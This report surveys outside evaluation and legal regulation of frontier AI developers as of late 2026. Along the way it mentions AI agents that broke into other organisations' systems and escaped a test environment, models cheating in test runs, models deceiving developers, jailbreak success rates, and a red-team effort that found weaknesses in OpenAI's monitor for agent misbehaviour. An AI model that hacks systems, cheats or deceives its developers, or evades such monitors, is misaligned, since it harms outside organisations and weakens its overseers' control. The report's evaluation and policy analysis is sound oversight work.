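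Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Syzov, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among them. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

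METR published its largest report so far on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

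METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. One index of test scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

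A doubling in the pace of progress is part of a threshold in Anthropic's framework. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes a much less certain line from that version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

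The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it hid how close the company thought it might be. Nobody could have discovered this from published documents. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

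METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a serious reason in a report about accelerating AI research. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't propose a better one without seeing it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas the terms it had announced three weeks earlier allowed redactions only in narrow categories. The next report will be a better test of those new terms.

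### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them.
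- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It has preliminarily agreed to a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and correct training runs.

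The terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A set subject for each organisation |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | More restricted; Apollo can speak freely only with pre-approved staff |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Assessors write their own reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
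| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None to METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will test at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes.

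Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a test, and OpenAI refused to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. They let readers see that information is missing while keeping the employee's claim private.

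Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also complained that none could read Slack, which OpenAI staff use for internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

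The programme is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier contracts. Excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 show that evaluators had to submit any publication for written approval and treat anything they discovered with an unreleased model as confidential. METR (2025) described one effect of the approval process. METR had reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. In discussing whether OpenAI had acted on advice to set clearer criteria for its danger thresholds, METR wanted to mention how a published paper differed from an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR said the removal did not change its conclusions. Under Apollo's new terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

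Most results from the pilots will come in 2027, since Transluce was due to start only in early December and Apollo has four months. The one earlier result came in October, when a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on three weeks of trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

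OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. No law obliges either of them to continue. If OpenAI lost interest after a critical report, Transluce could complain publicly but couldn't require another assessment.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An outside test does little good if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines whether companies act on such tests. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models.

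Most findings didn't call for action by a company. The study classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The response had to be specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding by the company.

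They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments did little more. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

Like the zeros in the White House study, the 86% is based only on public evidence, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower. A company might block a jailbreak without crediting the researchers who found it. The companies are still partly at fault, because they could publish a list of findings and responses afterwards. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, recording which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

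One paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. Neither Anthropic's arrangement with METR nor the terms published by Apollo and Transluce commit the developer to fixing what the evaluators find.

### Tests by rivals, and tests without permission

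In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the results. According to VentureBeat, models that reason before answering generally resisted jailbreaks well. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 did better on alignment than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4. This result is fairly believable because it was awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic also argued that companies benefit from sharing what they learn, because no single team can think of every useful test scenario.

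Rivals have the expertise and computing power that many outside groups lack, but they also have an interest in the result. Two companies that test each other might compete to find faults, or might go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. The exercise also covered models already on the market, so it couldn't show whether either company had tested its own models properly before launch.

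Outsiders can test released models without asking permission. METR did this with several Chinese models in 2025. The security company Gray Swan does it on a larger scale through its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in early December 2026 included 17 sets of tests and had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps its questions private and says it publishes every result. Three recent models scored as follows (lower is better).

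| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The rates in the first two columns are for a single jailbreak attempt. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and about a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure and repeat ideas that don't work, but a low rate per attempt doesn't guarantee that safeguards will withstand repeated attempts.

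The tracker is a good check on claims about how well a product's safeguards work. It also allows comparisons between models, which system cards rarely do, because one organisation runs the same tests on every model. It can't show what a company did before release. If Gray Swan finds a weakness in November, the developer may have missed it in October, found it and launched anyway, or introduced it in a later update. Only internal records would distinguish these cases. Testers using the public interface also can't test a model that the company keeps for its own staff.

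### How independent the evaluators are

The most common complaint is that companies pick their own inspectors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, rejected the comparison in remarks to CNBC that ifeng reported in Chinese (*Anthropic proposes "bank-style supervision"*, 2026). Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Hill said that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them and can ignore their conclusions. She conceded that bank supervision has its own failures, including examiners who grew too close to the banks.

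Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, agreed that evaluators have no veto but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision. This modest power has some value if the evaluator can later publish what the company knew.

Evaluators' financial ties to developers are easier to deal with than the question of how evaluators are selected. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on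 it financially.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access, and might soften a report to keep that access. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report in May and had more access by October than before, which is some evidence against this concern. But one case can't show how a company would react to a finding that threatened a major launch.

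Goodfire's position is less clear, but it is closer to a supplier than an independent evaluator. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

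Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after Amodei had called for publication "without editorial control". The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also limit developers' choice of evaluators in a field with few qualified groups. METR has agreements with both companies, and if it had to choose between them, one would lose its most experienced outside evaluator.

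Time also limits outside reviewers, who have sometimes had less than a week with a model before release and sometimes more than 20 working days. Embedded teams can avoid the rush before a launch, but Transluce's six weeks is a short time to review a large company's tests and thousands of records.

The science is also unsettled. OpenAI has pointed out that a modern model's score depends on both the model and the software that controls its tools and memory. Two competent evaluators could therefore test the same model and get different results, which is a good reason to publish the test set-up and use more than one evaluator. The developer's own tests have the same problem, so it does not justify leaving the testing to the developer.

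### Grades of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a week of reading documents to permanent access, so readers need to know how deep an audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of particular systems (level 1) to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (level 4). The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach level 1.

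Under the proposal, a customer or official could ask for a particular level without reading the contract, and a company could start at the lowest level while auditors develop better methods. The top levels will take much longer to reach, because an auditor who can't rely on the company's word needs independent ways to confirm which models exist and what they are doing.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, so that readers can judge the findings in light of the limits on access and publication.

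The value of the audits due under the September accord also depends on how deep they go. An auditor with a narrow brief could confirm that a company has a testing policy and a committee that receives reports on it. To check the 2023 pledges, an auditor would need the dated test records, the results the company did not publish and a list of the people who can access the weights.

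## How the pledges compare with binding rules

A regulator with legal powers can demand records that a company would rather withhold and penalise it for refusing, while an auditor hired by the company sees only what the contract allows. Since 2023 the US government, the European Union and three American states have turned parts of the pledges into binding rules, though the US federal rules lasted less than 15 months. The table compares these rules with the White House pledges. California, New York and Illinois share a column because their laws are so similar.

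| | White House pledges (2023) | Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | EU AI Act and its code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 16 signatories | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
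| Is testing required? | Yes, by the company's own methods | No, but companies had to report results | Yes | Only as the company's own framework provides |
| What the public gets | A report, with no deadline | Nothing | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | A framework, and a report by launch day |
| What the government gets | Whatever is "appropriate" | Training plans, test results, measures protecting weights | Documentation, risk reports, serious incidents | Serious incidents, summaries of risks from internal use |
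| Security of weights | "Appropriately secure" | No standard, but a duty to report | "Adequate" protection | The company describes its own practices |
| Who checks | Nobody by right | Commerce Department | The EU's AI Office | State officials; in Illinois also auditors, from 2028 |
| Cost of a breach | None directly | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat breaches in New York and Illinois |

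### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledges. Section 4.2, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on:

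- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and the physical and digital measures protecting them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done in response

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty also applied to companies that had only shown an intention to build such a model, so officials could learn of a project before it produced anything.

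Unlike the pledges, the order listed the information companies had to give officials, and it let officials see how each company protected its weights and ask questions about it.

Executive Order 14110 did not require companies to run tests, reach a particular level of security or delay a launch. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they had to give the government the results of any red-teaming they had done on subjects such as biological weapons and software flaws, so a company that had done none would have had little to report. The order did not require companies to disclose anything to the public.

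President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he issued another (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Nobody revoked the pledges, so they outlasted the binding order that had reinforced them. When the government next sought early information about unreleased models, in Executive Order 14409, it made the scheme voluntary.

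### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's law applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, have further duties under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

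Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. These duties correspond closely to the White House pledges on testing, information sharing and weight security. Companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025, except for models already on the market by that date, which must comply by August 2027.

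The article is short and leaves a lot open, such as how hard a company must try to draw out a model's abilities. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), or they can show it by other suitable means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

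Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it restricts innovation, but Kroet (2025) pointed out that companies have to meet the Act's obligations whether or not they sign. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it still has to test the model and report serious incidents, but it can't cite the code as evidence that its methods are good enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, noted that non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

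About 26 companies were among the first to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic has signed too. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article.

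The safety and security chapter is much more specific than the 2023 pledges. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

**Evaluation.** Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the requirement that these methods match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. The methods should also limit the risk that the model deceives its testers. A company that gave a model only one attempt at each task would struggle to meet that standard, but under pledge 1 it could still claim to have red-teamed the model.

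The *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute's copy) requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A company need not use them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

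Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it aims to defend against, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't require one of RAND's security levels, so companies have some choice. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, and the AI Office is entitled to ask whether that satisfies the code.

Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by launch, a report on the model's risks and how they have dealt with them. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, and two days to report that the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the code is weaker than pledge 6 on public reporting.

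### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, could only talk to companies about whether they were complying. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, require access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission still says it prefers dialogue with companies and would use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

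The fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. According to Christoph, 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion. A company that refuses a request for information or denies access for an evaluation can be fined up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of the most advanced models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not say which companies had received them.

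In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. According to Constantin's summary of the story in *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Legal powers let the AI Office demand more, whereas under the White House or Seoul commitments the companies could have stopped at the first set of documents. The requests are not a finding that either company broke the law.

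It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. It excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exclusion covers the tests. But the exclusion does not extend to testing in "real world conditions". A model that escapes from a test environment and attacks a real company is acting in the real world, though its developer never meant to test it there. If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as pledges 1 and 6, which apply only to public releases.

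The office may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. Christoph described the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small and cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has tried to widen its sources of information by setting up a secure channel for whistleblowers, another for businesses that build on the models, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

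### California's SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) described as a milder successor. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from the company's own use of its models.

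SB 53 closes two gaps in pledge 6. A company must publish its report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, so a report that appears six weeks after launch is late under the law. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to any third party for use, so it clearly covers limited releases such as Mythos Preview.

The report has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published text.

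In other respects, SB 53 is narrower than the pledges. It covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The pledges on testing and reporting also cover bias and other societal risks. SB 53 also lacks pledge 2's requirement that companies share information with one another. A signatory could therefore argue, at most, that SB 53 had replaced some of its 2023 promises.

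The duty to report incidents is narrower still. A company has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it. The summer's break-ins probably would not have counted either, because they injured nobody, and a model's deception of its developer counts only when it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. By contrast, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to a headline on Euractiv's site.

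SB 53 also protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. This could help with weight security, where an employee may be the only person able to notice a broken promise. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

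New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Much of the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, matches SB 53 word for word, but some of the differences are useful. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York also requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach it. Both laws require summaries of the risks from internal use every three months by default. A company can choose another reasonable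 schedule in California, but in New York officials must agree to the change.

New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered, and those that fail to register face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can write rules to implement the law, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. If companies publish vague frameworks, New York can therefore set more specific requirements without passing a new law.

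Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of compliance, which California and New York do not, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. It starts to apply in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

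Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an Illinois requirement that each large developer hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent in frontier safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied with its obligations or materially departed from them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These terms are firmer than those of most current evaluators, whose access depends on the developer's consent. But the developer still chooses the auditor and makes the first decision about what to redact.

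All three states use the same computing threshold. It has the advantage of being a number, but it measures the computing used in training, not the danger of the resulting model. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability to a third each year. Two years later, an equally capable model would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would still exceed the EU's threshold but would no longer be covered by the American laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, and to consider whether people outside a company can verify which models the definitions cover. At present they often can't, because developers rarely publish how much computing they used.

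### Frameworks that companies write themselves

The state laws require each large developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but they don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop or a level of security it must reach. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined even if the rule it broke goes further than anything the legislature required. This turns part of the Seoul commitment into law, but each company still decides how much to promise.

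Holding developers to their own frameworks can penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every month and runs eleven tests in a year, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and runs two. Only the first has broken its framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

California's SB 53 also lets a company change its framework. The company must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, and the law doesn't let the state reject either. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. When it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy two months later, that did not necessarily change what California could enforce.

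The EU's code also has companies write their own frameworks and decide which risks are acceptable. But companies have an underlying legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a framework is too weak even if the company follows it perfectly. Illinois's auditors will mainly check whether companies follow their frameworks.

The first public accusation under SB 53 depended on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 Fortune reported that The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with that rating, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that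 the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. It said it was confident that it had complied.

Only California's attorney general can take such a case to court, and no court has ruled on this one. Even so, the law had already given critics more to cite than a broken promise, which was all they had against Google over its late model card a year earlier. In this case, a watchdog could point to a published rule, a published test result and a possible penalty of $1 million.

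That penalty is small for the companies that might pay it. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. California's limit applies to each violation, so fines for several breaches could add up, and a public lawsuit would also hurt the company. But the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain a week's lead over its rivals by skipping a test.

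Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assessed California's approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies have most of the expertise, and then checks their claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and says the state still has to build its ability to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. How detailed the frameworks will be is, in the report's view, an open question that California's early decisions will settle.

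The report is a guide to carrying out the law. It does not measure the law's effects, which would be hard to find after less than a year. Several people involved in the report also have ties to the state or to AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the state working group whose principles the law follows, and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Their expertise probably made the report more practical, but it is not a fully independent assessment.

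### When a broken promise becomes illegal

A company can face legal consequences for a voluntary promise even if no AI law covers it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, but not that the company was required to make the statement.

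In 2020, for example, the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of claiming for years that end-to-end encryption protected its users' calls, when Zoom held keys that could have given it access to them. No law required Zoom to offer that kind of encryption. The settlement required Zoom to run a proper security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Zoom paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deception of this kind. The agency can seek penalties if a company later breaks its settlement, so Zoom's promise became fully enforceable only once the settlement was in place.

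The same reasoning could apply to AI safety claims, provided they are specific. Suppose a developer's product page tells customers that independent experts tested a model before release, but the developer's records show that the experts received it a week after launch. The claim is false, and a business choosing a model might well rely on it. A promise as vague as "appropriately secure" would be much harder to challenge on these grounds. Promises in a White House document are also less directly addressed to customers than claims on a product page. A company that openly withdraws a promise is harder to accuse than one that leaves it on its website and ignores it.

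SB 53 and the RAISE Act directly forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The state doesn't have to show that a consumer relied on the statement. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, even if they turn out to be wrong.

In Europe, the Commission can also make a company's commitments legally binding if the company offers them to deal with a serious risk that the AI Office has raised. According to Christoph, the procedure resembles one that the Commission already uses in competition cases. The company would still write its own commitments, but it would negotiate them with a regulator and could be fined for breaking them.

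In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

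The FTC can use a subpoena to collect evidence without accusing a company of wrongdoing. It has not publicly identified any statement it considers false, and nothing known about the inquiry shows that it concerns the White House or Seoul commitments. The inquiry could lead to a case like Zoom's, a settlement about privacy alone, or no action. Anthropic has warned that it could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

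### Bills in Congress

None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release. According to Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. All three proposals would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

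The proposed laws differ in how much they require before a model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause others.

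### Speed, penalties and the chemical industry

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they came first. Seven companies agreed to the White House pledges in July 2023. SB 53 took effect two and a half years after the pledges, and the EU could not enforce its rules until three years after them. Without the pledges, outsiders would have had even less to hold developers to during that period. Voluntary commitments are also easier to correct as testing methods change.

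But companies have used the same freedom to promise less, as several did with their commitments to pause. A law is harder to weaken quietly, though New York's reduced penalties and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 show that governments retreat too. Legal force also doesn't solve the problem of self-reporting. Most of what California receives comes from the developer, and an official who reads a summary of a risk assessment learns little beyond what the company chose to include. The main exception is the EU, which has the power to test models itself, though its AI Office has yet to show that it can use that power well.

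Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. After a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. For more than a decade the programme resembled the AI pledges in that members reported on their own progress, with no outside certification and no real punishment for falling short.

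*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants in the 2013 study was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

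In a separate study, however, the same two economists estimated that the programme cut accidents by 69.3%, or 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, which implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. Both studies compare companies that chose to join with companies that did not, and statistical methods can only partly correct for that choice.

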